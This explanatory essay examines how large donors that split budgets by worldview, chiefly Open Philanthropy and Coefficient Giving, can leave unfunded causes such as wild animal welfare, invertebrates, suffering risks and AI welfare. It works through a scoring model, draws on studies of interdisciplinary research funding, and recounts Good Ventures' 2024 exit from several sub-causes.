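# Causes that fall between philanthropic budgets: wild animals, invertebrates, suffering risks and AI welfare

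## Why do some donors divide their money by worldview?

A large donor that practises worldview diversification splits its charitable budget among several outlooks on what does the most good. Staff judge each grant by the standard of the outlook whose share would fund it. The best-known grantmaker to use this approach is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, so how it divides its budget matters a good deal to small fields that depend on it. Some causes do not fit neatly into any one share of the budget, including wild animal welfare, insect and shrimp welfare, research on suffering risks (the risk of a future that contains suffering on a vast scale), and AI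 welfare, which concerns the possible interests of AI systems.

### What a common scale does

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. He wanted a loose term because people who disagree about giving to help chickens often cannot say whether they disagree about facts (do chickens suffer?), values (do humans come first anyway?) or method (should anyone trust a calculation built on guessed numbers?).

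One way to handle such disagreements is to rank every grant on a single scale and fund whatever comes top. Karnofsky used two estimates of the time to show how much that ranking depends on the value given to a hen's life. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one hen-year for a cent. Anyone who values a hen-year as highly as a human year must conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. Someone who values the human year 10 to 100 times as much would still favor the campaigns, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Someone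 who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters would conclude that the campaigns do no good.

The two uses of money do equal good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and it would be odd if the true ratio were so close to that figure. Karnofsky expected a more careful statistical treatment to narrow the gap between the two uses, though he could not say by how much.

Averaging over one's doubts about how much animals' interests count does not help much. Open Philanthropy returned to the problem in 2018 with an example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count for 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing, which averages to 0.5%. If cage-free reforms improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, they are worth as much as improving 5 human years per dollar. That is 2,500 times as much as the best ordinary charities for humans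 achieve, if those charities improve one human year per $500. Suppose a donor then learns of a rare-disease treatment that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. It is 1,000 times better than any other way to help humans, but less than half as good as the next cage-free reform, so a donor who follows these estimates would turn it down. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

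The same beliefs can also favor different causes depending on the unit of value. Suppose a donor is 10% confident in a view on which a chicken's life counts for at least 1% of a human's, and 90% confident in a view on which it counts for nothing. If the value of a human life is fixed at 1 under both views, a chicken's life averages at least 0.1% of a human's, which is enough, given the figures for hens, to send a great deal of money to animals. If the value of a chicken's life is fixed at 1 instead, a human life is worth at most 100 on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical too and the money goes to humans. Open Philanthropy found the first calculation more intuitive but had no clear principle for preferring it.

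### The 2018 plan

Before its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy tried, very roughly, to compare grants in every field with giving cash to poor people. Under the plan, staff would instead divide the available capital into buckets and compare each grant only with the last dollar they would otherwise spend from the same bucket.

Open Philanthropy planned to base most of the division on three worldviews. A long-termist donor judges a grant by its effect on the odds that civilisation turns out well in the long run. A near-termist, human-centric donor judges it by the good that someone could in principle observe within about fifty years, and gives non-human animals no weight. A near-termist, animal-inclusive donor uses the same short horizon but gives most relevant species of fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of a human's moral weight; that list does not include insects or shrimp. Long-termism also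 has human-centric and animal-inclusive forms, but Open Philanthropy treated them as almost the same in practice. It expected to recommend at least half of all capital for long-termist work and a substantial share for animal-inclusive work, most of it on farm animals.

Open Philanthropy started from an equal split between the buckets, which it called "blunt and unprincipled". It wanted to adjust the shares for how plausible each worldview seemed, how much was at stake if it were true, and what bargains advocates of the different views might have struck with one another. Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision. The shares remained unsettled for some time. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, the aim for 2018 was only to get a preliminary sense of how far to expand near-termist budgets and how much to hold back for later long-termist work.

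Donors also had a practical reason for separate budgets. A specialist in farm animals knows a lot about farm animal grants but little about pandemics, so comparing every grant with every other would require pooling the knowledge of many specialists. It is easier to set a fairly stable budget for each field and let its specialists choose the grants.

### The arguments for and against dividing

The easiest argument to check is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that once a donor was giving tens of millions of dollars a year in a field like farm animal welfare, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a tenth of a donor's budget achieves 5 units of good in the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Spreading the money evenly yields 9 + 5 = 14 units, while putting it all into the best yields 2 × 5 = 10. Spreading also guards against mistakes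 in judging the worldviews, because if one turns out to be far more valuable than it looked, the donor is already funding it.

By the same arithmetic, giving everything to the best worldview does more expected good once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Helping hens came out 100 to 10,000 times as good as bed nets on any view that gave hens real weight, so on a common scale diminishing returns of this size cannot justify funding bed nets. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument needs worldviews of roughly similar expected value. He thought the plausible worldviews met this condition, all things considered, because reasonable people who knew the arguments for each still rejected them, but he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally.

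Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a 2025 restatement of the policy, argues mainly that worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning that they share no obvious measure of value. For example, a utilitarian may treat human and animal suffering alike, while others may think this misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering, and no exchange rate settles that disagreement. Coefficient Giving therefore allocates money largely by how credible it finds each worldview. It concedes that the claim of incommensurability is controversial, and that a donor who acts on it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard.

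Karnofsky also made a fairness argument based on the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment about what rules people would accept before they knew their own position. People with different values who did not yet know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did should put some money into each person's favourite cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. On the guess that ten times the money does twice the good, the rich person gives up only about half of the good the money could have done by their own values, and everyone else gains a great deal compared with getting nothing.

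Dividing money also preserves option value. An organisation that keeps staff in many fields can expand quickly in any of them if its opinions change, and it can advise donors who do not share its best guess. This mainly benefits very large donors. Karnofsky did not think dividing made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

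The main argument against dividing is that investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist cannot go bankrupt by doing no good. On this argument, a donor who cares only about the expected amount of good should fund whichever worldview offers the most, even if it is unlikely to be right. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the others, a 1% chance that it is right is enough to justify choosing it. This is hard to answer for someone who thinks the worldviews can be compared on a common scale and takes the estimates for hens at face value.

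Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, raised an objection that holds even if different values cannot be measured on a common scale. A donor might give each of two causes, A and B, a fixed sum every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next dollar would buy 10 units of good in A or 2 in B in the first year, and 4 in either in the second. If the donor moved a dollar from B to A in the first year and a dollar back in the second, A would end up 6 units ahead and B 2 units ahead, each by its own measure. Fixed budgets rule out that gain. Sempere accepted that trading between worldviews could fix the flaw, and that Open Philanthropy's actual scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one criticised. Such trades may be hard to find, however. In Sempere's judgement, methods for estimating the value of grants were fairly advanced in global health,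 at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

### The four worldviews today

Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing favours evidence and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people. Global Catastrophic Risk covers unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. Scientific and Technological Progress focuses on improvements in discovery and innovation that compound over time. The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to non-human animals. The list no longer names long-termism. Global Catastrophic Risk has more or less replaced it, though its stated scope is narrower than the whole long-run future.

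These budgets are not fully separate. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in March 2026 that the organisation tries to equalise the return on the last dollar within cause areas "and sometimes across" them. Nearly every fund had a bigger budget that year, but some decisions between worldviews were still zero-sum. Donors also choose where to draw the lines between worldviews. In a technical account of its global health work, Open Philanthropy left open whether that portfolio should itself contain several worldviews.

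### Buckets, bars and orphan causes

A bucket is a share of a donor's money reserved for one worldview or purpose and spent by its own criteria. Its bar is the good done per dollar, measured in the bucket's own terms, by the least cost-effective grant its managers will make. Those terms are fairly exact in global health, where Coefficient Giving converts health and income gains into a common unit, the "Coefficient Giving dollar". The unit in the earlier Open Philanthropy framework was the value of one extra dollar to a person with an income of $50,000. The framework assumed that this value is inversely proportional to income, so an extra dollar counts a hundred times as much for someone living on $500. No comparable unit covers both the welfare of hens and the survival of civilisation.

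The bar a project must clear for funding depends on how much money is available, so a project that fails one year may pass the next without having changed. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) put Coefficient Giving's total commitment to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years and noted that more funding naturally lowers what GiveWell's marginal grant achieves.

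An orphan cause is one that has value under several worldviews but is neither assigned to any bucket nor funded from one. The phrase is a convenient label, not an established term. Orphan causes can have quite different histories, which an outsider can't tell apart from the absence of grants alone.

Some causes fit none of a donor's buckets. Coefficient Giving says that its four worldviews are not exhaustive, and the 2018 definitions show how a cause can be left out. Taken literally, a human-centric standard gives shrimp no weight, and an animal-inclusive standard written for fish, birds and mammals does not mention them.

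In other cases a bucket covers the cause, but nobody has the job of making something happen. This matters because a neglected field often has nothing ready to fund. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that many of its best grants came only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated an organisation, and that the eventual grants were far above the bar for funding. Even well-funded fields have such gaps. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, but in 2026 its *Project Tailwind* still appealed for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" in AI safety.

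A cause can also go unfunded when a funder is responsible for it but finds that the projects on offer fall below its bar. Malaria has dedicated funders and, since November 2026, a further $2 billion, but GiveWell's new partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, will support only work that clears GiveWell's threshold. A malaria project that falls short has been considered and rejected. Whether the rejection is fair depends on whether the funder's measure captures the project's benefits.

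Why do causes that several worldviews value end up without a budget? What might we learn about paying for AI welfare from the record of wild animals, invertebrates and suffering risks? When is a missing budget a mistake, rather than a fair judgment of the cause?

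## Why can a cause that several worldviews value end up with no money?

When staff compare each grant only with the last grant from the same bucket, nobody adds up a project's value across all the buckets. Every programme can then be right, by its own standard, to reject a project that would be a good use of the donor's money overall.

A project's score in a bucket is the good it does per dollar, by that bucket's standard, divided by the bucket's bar. Suppose the last grant from a health bucket buys a year of healthy life for $100. A project that buys a year for $200 does half as much good per dollar, so it scores 0.5. The bucket's managers would fund a project on their own if it scored 1 or more. A negative score means that the project does harm by the bucket's standard. Scores have no units, so a donor can compare a score for hens with a score for pandemics without deciding how to weigh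 helping hens against preventing pandemics.

### Four projects and three rules

Imagine a donor with three buckets: one near-termist and human-centric, one near-termist and animal-inclusive, and one long-termist. Four imaginary proposals arrive.

Project A would help farmers use fewer antibiotics. It would slow the spread of resistant infections among people, get some animals out of crowded barns and slightly lower the risk of a pandemic. Project B would vaccinate dogs against rabies, which mainly saves human lives. Project C is an awareness campaign about farm hygiene that would help a little with human health, animal welfare and pandemic prevention. Project D would hand out cheap kits for making vaccines. The kits would help people and livestock but also make it easier to grow dangerous viruses.

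| Project | Human-centric score | Animal-inclusive score | Long-termist score | Total | Strictest-bar rule | Any-bucket rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Reject | Reject | Fund |
| B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Reject | Fund | Fund |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.8 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Under the strictest-bar rule, a project must clear the bar of every bucket it touches, and all four projects fail. The rule penalises B for doing extra good. Without its small benefits for animals and the long-run future, B would touch only the human-centric bucket, score 1.3 there and get funding.

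Under the any-bucket rule, one passing score is enough, so B gets funded and A does not. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan came close to this rule, since funding for a grant did not depend on what managers of the other buckets thought of it.

The joint rule adds the scores and funds any cause whose total reaches 1, so it funds A, which is the orphan. C has some value under every worldview, but it does not deserve a grant, because its total is only 0.6 and the donor would do more good by leaving the money where it was.

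D would pass easily if the donor counted only its benefits, which add up to 1.4. The score of −0.6 means that for every dollar spent on D, the long-termist bucket would have to spend another 60 cents, at its usual effectiveness, to make up for the damage. The any-bucket rule doesn't count that damage. If D's human-centric score rose from 0.9 to 1, the rule would fund it, even though its total would be only 0.9. Some harms may be impossible to make up for with money, and a donor who thinks so might reasonably allow a veto on any project that is seriously wrong under one of the worldviews. This veto would be much narrower than the one under the strictest-bar rule, which also lets a manager block a project for doing too little good.

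### Why the scores add up

The case for adding scores rests on what each bucket would give up. Suppose A costs $1 million, and the human-centric bucket pays $417,000, the animal-inclusive bucket $333,000 and the long-termist bucket $250,000. The human-centric bucket gives up $417,000 of its weakest grants and gets as much good, by its own standard, as $500,000 of them would have done. That is a 20% gain, and the other two buckets gain in the same proportion. A bucket gains whenever its share of the cost is smaller than its score. If no score is negative, managers can find shares that leave every bucket better off whenever the total score is above 1, but no split of C's cost could do that. How managers would agree on a split is a separate problem.

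Economists call this a public-goods problem. A buyer can sensibly compare the price of a loaf of bread with their own benefit, because the loaf feeds only whoever eats it. But a street light serves everyone who walks past, so a resident who makes the same comparison will refuse to pay for a light that the residents together would gladly buy. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the right amount of a shared good: the total that all its users would give up for a little more of it equals what that little more costs. The joint rule applies this condition to buckets.

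Shared benefits can also leave a cause with too little money rather than none. Suppose research on a disease that affects pigs and people initially scores 1.2 in both the human-centric and the animal-inclusive bucket, and each score falls by 0.1 for every million dollars spent. After $2 million, both scores are 1 and neither manager will pay for more. But the combined score is still 2 and doesn't fall to 1 until spending reaches $7 million, so $5 million of worthwhile work goes unfunded. Each manager would also rather the other paid for the first $2 million, since the findings are just as useful to a manager who didn't pay.

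Neighbours may fail to fund a street light they all want because each has their own money and can pretend not to care about the light. A single donor controls all of its budgets and can tell staff to add up the scores that each worldview gives a cause. If a cause that several worldviews value still gets no money from that donor, the reason must be how the donor divides the work, or doubts about adding the scores together.

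Some of those doubts are reasonable, because the scores depend on how the donor has already divided the money. If the long-termist bucket received enough extra money to halve its bar, A's long-termist score would double to 0.6 and its total would rise to 1.5, though nothing about farming or antibiotics had changed. Adding scores avoids setting a direct exchange rate between hens and humans, but the budget split implies one, so a donor who doubts the split should also doubt the totals.

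Adding the scores also goes wrong when two buckets reflect the same values. Suppose a donor has separate long-termist budgets for pandemics and AI risk, and a project scores 0.6 in each. The total is 1.2, but funding the project would be a mistake. The managers of both budgets care about the same long-run future, so they both lose when either budget gives up a dollar of other grants, and a dollar spent on the project buys only 60 cents' worth of what they both want. The rule works cleanly only when the managers of one bucket are indifferent to the grants that another bucket gives up. Real worldviews lie somewhere between complete agreement and complete indifference.

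The estimate for A could also be wrong, since its small margin over the bar comes from adding three guesses. If staff had overestimated each score by a quarter, the true total would be 0.96, below the bar. Advocates can always find one more worldview that might see a slight benefit in their project, and they have less reason to look for slight harms. Projects like A are also probably uncommon, because a project designed for one goal will usually beat a mixed one at that goal. But A only has to beat the weakest grants in the buckets, and a very large donor may be making many of those.

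The model limits how large the loss can be. An orphan must score below 1 in every bucket, or some manager would already have funded it, so with three buckets its total must be below 3. A critic who thinks a donor is neglecting something a hundred times better than its usual grants therefore needs another explanation, perhaps that nobody at the organisation has looked at the cause, or that the staff have looked and disagree with the critic about the scores.

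The rare-disease treatment in Open Philanthropy's 2018 example was like project B, exceptional by one worldview's standard. Separate buckets make room for such "outlier opportunities" because each bucket can fund what is exceptional by its own worldview's standard, but this doesn't help project A, which isn't exceptional by any of those standards.

### How an organisation loses track of a project

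In practice, nobody may ever see the three scores for A together. A farm animal specialist can estimate the 0.4 and an infectious disease specialist can estimate the 0.5, but neither has much reason to ask the other. The applicant receives separate refusals and may reasonably conclude that the way to get funded is to rewrite the project for one programme and drop the rest.

Stable budgets make it harder to add a cause that was left out at first. Open Philanthropy intended to phase in large budget changes over several years. It also expected to stay in fields where it had staff and relationships, even if slightly better ones came along, because switching was hard on both the grantmaker and its grantees. It thought raising a cause's budget was much easier than cutting it. These policies are good for charities that already have funding, but they make opening a programme a commitment of many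 years, and a cause with middling scores in several worldview buckets is a weak candidate for that.

A new programme also has fixed costs. Suppose salaries and research cost $1 million a year, and the field can use $2 million a year in grants with a total score of 1.2. The donor then spends $3 million to do as much good as $2.4 million would have done elsewhere. The programme would break even with $5 million of grants and come out well ahead with $20 million. So every project in a small field could pass the joint rule even though a programme to find and fund them would fail it. Open Philanthropy guessed in 2018 that a funder might need to spend about $20 million a year in some policy fields to attract the best staff and grantees, though it thought it could do significant work in others for less.

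A grantmaker can avoid much of the fixed cost by assigning the cause to someone already on staff. But that person's budget still belongs to a bucket, and A will score at most 0.5 in any of them. To avoid that limit, the donor has to set aside money that is allocated by a different test.

Open Philanthropy had done something like this for other work. In 2018 it planned to spend at least $50 million a year each on scientific research and policy, for five years or more. It said the benefits of both programmes cut across worldviews. Scientific advisers, for instance, could help assess research relevant to any of them. It was willing to fund some of this work even where no single worldview would have ranked it best on direct effects alone. But the shared benefits it created these budgets for were largely its own expertise, its range of advisers and its standing with other donors, which its leaders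 could see for themselves. No programme manager stood to gain in the same way from a field that none of them worked in.

Approval procedures can be another obstacle. If three reviewers each like 70% of proposals, and their tastes are unrelated, 97% of proposals will please at least one of them but only 34% will please all three. An organisation that gives each reviewer a veto therefore comes close to applying the strictest-bar rule, whatever its written policy. The 2018 plan gave managers no veto over one another's grants. A donor can still close a field regardless of its scores, as happened to several causes in 2024.

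### One bucket for two views of the future

Scores also depend on how the donor divides worldviews. Open Philanthropy merged the human-centric and animal-inclusive forms of long-termism in 2018 because it believed it could judge both by the same measure, the odds that civilisation would at some point reach a "highly enlightened, empowered, and robust state".

For the largest grants this was a sensible shortcut. A pandemic that ended civilisation would end what both kinds of long-termist hoped for, and Open Philanthropy expected work on catastrophic risks to look strong by both standards. Two separate budgets would have funded many of the same things and created the double-counting problem described above, with both sets of managers claiming the same gain in humanity's chances of survival.

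The two views disagree about projects that would change what the future contains without changing how likely it is to arrive. Suppose a project to make factory farming less likely to spread and persist for centuries scores 1.5 for a long-termist who gives animals weight and 0.1 for one who does not. With two buckets, the animal-inclusive manager would fund it. With a single bucket, a manager who averaged the two views would score it 0.8 and turn it down. If the staff of that bucket measured only its effect on the risk of catastrophe, they might score it at zero. The word "enlightened" leaves room for concern about animals, but that helps only if someone turns that concern into a criterion for judging grants.

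A merged bucket can also hide harm. A project that helps civilisation survive and expand might look excellent to a human-centric long-termist, but much worse to a long-termist who cares about animals and expects farming to expand too. Scoring the project on a single measure hides this disagreement.

Open Philanthropy did mention another reason for caring about the distant future: reducing the odds of a vast future filled with suffering. In practice, it considered this "a much narrower target to hit" than reducing the odds of extinction. That judgement about how much good a dollar could do may have been right. But when a cause is placed in a broader bucket rather than its own, it may have no separate score that funders can revise in light of later evidence.

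### Do projects that span fields do worse elsewhere?

Research funding offers a partial test, because many public agencies divide money by discipline much as some philanthropists divide it by worldview. But physicists and chemists on a grant panel both want good science, whereas the managers of two worldview budgets may disagree about what is good. Evidence from research funding is therefore relevant to the effects of specialist reviewers and divided budgets, but hardly relevant to the problem of values that can't be compared on a common scale.

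The largest study of the question, *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), covers all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants chose from 1,238 research fields and gave each one they chose a percentage weight. The study scores each proposal's interdisciplinarity between 0 and 1 from these choices, with a formula that ecologists use to measure biodiversity. A proposal in a single field gets 0. The score rises as the weights become more even and the fields more distant, so a project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

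Success fell steadily as the number rose. The fitted curve implies that about 20.5% of single-field proposals won funding, compared with 14.7% of those at the far end of the scale, a drop of more than a quarter. The pattern held after adjustment for the year, the main field, the number of fields and the type of university. It also appeared in nearly every discipline, which counts against the explanation that partners from low-success fields merely lowered the success of applicants from high-success ones. If that were the cause, applicants from low-success fields should have gained from the partnership, and mostly they did not.

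Even so, about one in seven of the most interdisciplinary proposals in the Australian system succeeded. The disadvantage they faced may also have been fair. Bromham and colleagues suggested that reviewers may be poorly equipped to judge every part of a mixed proposal, but they acknowledged that such proposals might be less focused or weaker on average. Teams from distant fields spend time learning to work together, and may produce less as a result. In the terms of the model, the losing proposals could be As or Cs, and we can't tell which from success rates alone.

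Two other studies suggest that quality is only part of the explanation. Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, observed grant panels at various funders and interviewed their members. Reviewers tended to judge only part of a proposal and to favour their own field's approaches, and panel discussion could preserve or even strengthen these habits. The study was exploratory and gives no estimate of how many good proposals failed as a result. Fini, in *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move*, reported that colleagues penalised interdisciplinary researchers more heavily the better those researchers performed. If weak work were the only cause, the penalty should shrink as performance improved.

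The clearest contrary result comes from COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology), which funds international research networks and does not use disciplinary panels. It puts all proposals into one pool, lets each applicant name up to five research areas and looks for reviewers with matching expertise. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, examined 1,928 COST proposals from 2015 to 2017, with 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers. The degree of interdisciplinarity made a negligible difference to the scores, and this did not vary with the reviewers' own expertise. The researchers also found no sign of turf wars between disciplines.

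*Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, Seeber's (2022) plain-language account of the work, suggests why panels might matter. A proposal that combines physics and chemistry has to go to one panel or the other. If it goes to the physicists, they compare it with pure physics proposals, and it may look like an inferior version of those. This describes well what happens to A when a single programme considers it. But Seeber acknowledged that the precise mechanism was uncertain, and COST differs from the Australian programme in more than its panels. It funds networks, where a wide spread of expertise may be attractive in itself. A fairer test would have one funder send the same proposals through both systems.

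British grant records look even more encouraging, at first sight, for researchers who cross boundaries. The seven disciplinary research councils awarded 44,419 grants between 2006 and 2018, and over that period the share of investigators funded by more than one council rose from about 17% to 26%. These researchers published about as many papers per grant as similar colleagues funded by a single council, but their papers drew fewer citations in the first five years. Among 709 pairs of investigators with comparable records up to 2010, the one funded by several councils won more grants, and more money in total, between 2011 and 2018.

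That finding does not contradict the Australian result, because the British records leave out rejected proposals. Researchers who work across fields may fail more often but also apply more often. More importantly for orphan causes, a scientist can win money from two councils with two separate projects, each clearly within one council's field. In the model, that scientist has two projects like B. The finding shows that versatile people can do well in a divided system, but it gives little evidence about whether a project like A can.

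The British comparison included only investigators who had already won grants. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, studied 154,021 researchers to find out why most science remains disciplinary despite decades of calls for change, and pointed to career impediments in interdisciplinary biomedical research. If such obstacles drive people out early, looking only at those who remain will make the interdisciplinary path seem more successful than it is. Organisations founded around orphan causes could give the same false impression, since those that never found a first funder leave no accounts to study.

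### The evidence from company shares

Sociologists have looked for a similar penalty in markets. In *The categorical imperative*, Zuckerman (1999) argued that products depend on critics who specialise in a category, and that a product those critics ignore will confuse buyers and sell for less. Zuckerman tested this on the American stock market from 1985 to 1994, treating companies as the products, industries as the categories and securities analysts as the critics. Companies that the specialists in their industries did not cover had lower share prices. The idea transfers easily to philanthropy, where a charity without a programme officer is in a similar position.

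Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of the original study's three sets of results. With data that Zuckerman shared, they traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original and to differences between the sets of analyst data. The results were also not robust when they tried a wide range of other reasonable assumptions and a later period. Specialist critics may still matter in some markets, but Zuckerman's study is no longer a good reason to think that lacking them costs an organisation money.

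### A funder that found the gap

The best documented real case resembling project A comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that unites the British research councils. UKRI (2026) acknowledged that, even under its existing arrangements for work that crossed councils, at least 51% of an application had to fall within one council's remit, and that some applications could not meet this condition. It also acknowledged that reviewers often judged interdisciplinary proposals from the standpoint of a single discipline, so that proposals fell between the "cracks".

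The 51% condition determines who owns a proposal, and the score model has no direct equivalent. Still, A's benefits are roughly 42% human-centric, 33% animal-inclusive and 25% long-termist, so a donor who applied the same requirement to these shares could not assign A to any of the three budgets. The donor would assign B, whose benefits are 81% human-centric, to the human-centric budget.

UKRI responded by creating a separate budget, through a pilot scheme it developed in 2023 for research spanning at least two councils. According to UKRI, the scheme spent £65 million on 68 projects in two rounds. UKRI recruited assessors from many fields and trained them to judge how well a proposal integrated its disciplines. The funded projects included bio-inspired robots for delivering cancer drugs and economic models to give early warning of climate tipping points. In its foreword to the evaluation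 by Davé, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme*, UKRI calls the scheme "highly effective in achieving its aims". UKRI also helped to prepare the evaluation, so it isn't fully independent. UKRI has nevertheless decided not to continue the scheme in its current form, and has set up a group to work out how to apply the lessons to its other funding.

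UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) Pilot Scheme* (2026) reports a survey that asked 650 respondents what they would have done without the pilot. The largest group, 41%, would have reworked the proposal for another of UKRI's applicant-led schemes. A further 23% would have tried a different funder, and 20% would have tried one of UKRI's strategic programmes. Most applicants therefore thought they could have sought funding elsewhere, but the survey recorded their intentions, not how those applications would have fared. A proposal reworked to suit one council may also lose the part that made it worth funding jointly.

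None of this shows a funder adopting the strictest-bar rule. UKRI's 51% condition requires one main owner, but it doesn't require every council to rank the project above its own last grant. The Australian results would fit if every reviewer had an effective veto, but they would fit equally well if one panel judged each proposal mainly by its own field's standards, or if the mixed proposals were weaker. For the philanthropic funders discussed here, the strictest bar is inferred from what went unfunded. Open Philanthropy's written rule from 2018 was much closer to the any-bucket rule, which is enough to leave A without a grant.

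## Why did the largest donor leave several of these causes in 2024?

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures had added many fields quickly as it raised its giving, and had underestimated how much of its leaders' time and energy each would take. Its leaders now wanted to concentrate on strategies where they felt "more bought in". Good Ventures said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and admitted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

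### Which causes Good Ventures left

The announcement didn't list the affected causes, but Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave one example when he shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Good Ventures did not plan to fund research on whether digital minds might be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Berger described this as a potential focus area that his staff had wanted to explore, so Good Ventures was declining to enter a field rather than closing an established programme.

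A commenter gave the longer list: wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing. The commenter thought the list was nearly complete for animal causes but was unsure which uses of gene editing it covered.

Later evidence supports the animal entries. Good Ventures' grant record *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* (2024) describes $200,000 awarded that July as an "exit grant". Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that conducts and funds research, confirmed that it was losing the donor that provided about half its budget. A staff member at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, confirmed that the donor was leaving both farmed invertebrates and wild animals, but could only speculate that the change had also cost the organisation money for work on digital sentience.

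Good Ventures hoped other donors would take on some of the work it was leaving. One commenter asked how those donors were supposed to find out about the work on wild animals and invertebrates when Berger had named only digital minds.

### Moskovitz's reasons

In answers on the forum, Moskovitz wrote that money had come to feel almost unlimited and that Good Ventures had wrongly assumed everything else was too. He considered energy, attention and political influence scarcer than capital.

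Moskovitz spent some energy on nearly every cause he funded, and found this harder when he lacked conviction. His example was funding insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about it for a long time and believed he could be convinced, but he hadn't been yet. Insect welfare took little money, but farm animal welfare contained more and more small areas like it, and the burden kept growing. He was more willing to accept anxiety about retribution for his political work, because he believed in that work.

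Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money supported, and did not want to find that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker to fund unusual work, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. In 2019, for example, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still thought he backed him, and a public statement did little to change their minds.

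Moskovitz first tried to deal with such problems one grant at a time. That failed because he could not reliably tell, when making a grant, whether he would later regret it. He then made broader cuts, choosing areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high.

He argued that research on digital minds could hurt other people's safety work by giving the impression that worries about AI safety depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He still thought digital minds deserved moral concern, but he wanted a different funder to support the research and explain it to the public, because Good Ventures was already fully occupied with AI safety. He felt much the same about insects, and would have preferred someone who felt strongly about them to take the lead.

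### The dispute over reputation

Moskovitz's most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't think the areas were valuable, and that Open Philanthropy lacked the time to persuade them. He also guessed that they had strong opinions about anything that might harm their reputations, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them other problems.

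Moskovitz first replied that the guess about reputation and weirdness was basically right, though he thought the costs fell on the wider movement too. Many readers took this as an admission that the decision was about public relations, and he withdrew it. He said he had been agreeing with the part about other costs, and called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow way to think about the decision. Habryka replied that he had never meant only public relations either.

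Another commenter pointed out that most of the past year's hostile press had concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding, such as AI safety, so avoiding bad press was probably not the only aim. But Moskovitz replied that doing fewer controversial things would still attract less criticism, which shows that reputation played some part. His comments as a whole suggest that criticism was one of several burdens he was unwilling to bear for causes he didn't strongly believe in.

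Habryka also disputed that Good Ventures was simply shortening its list of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority, but it could no longer get grants. To him this looked more like a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz accepted that he had used broad strokes. Habryka had a stake in the argument, but as a grantee he also knew first-hand how the policy worked.

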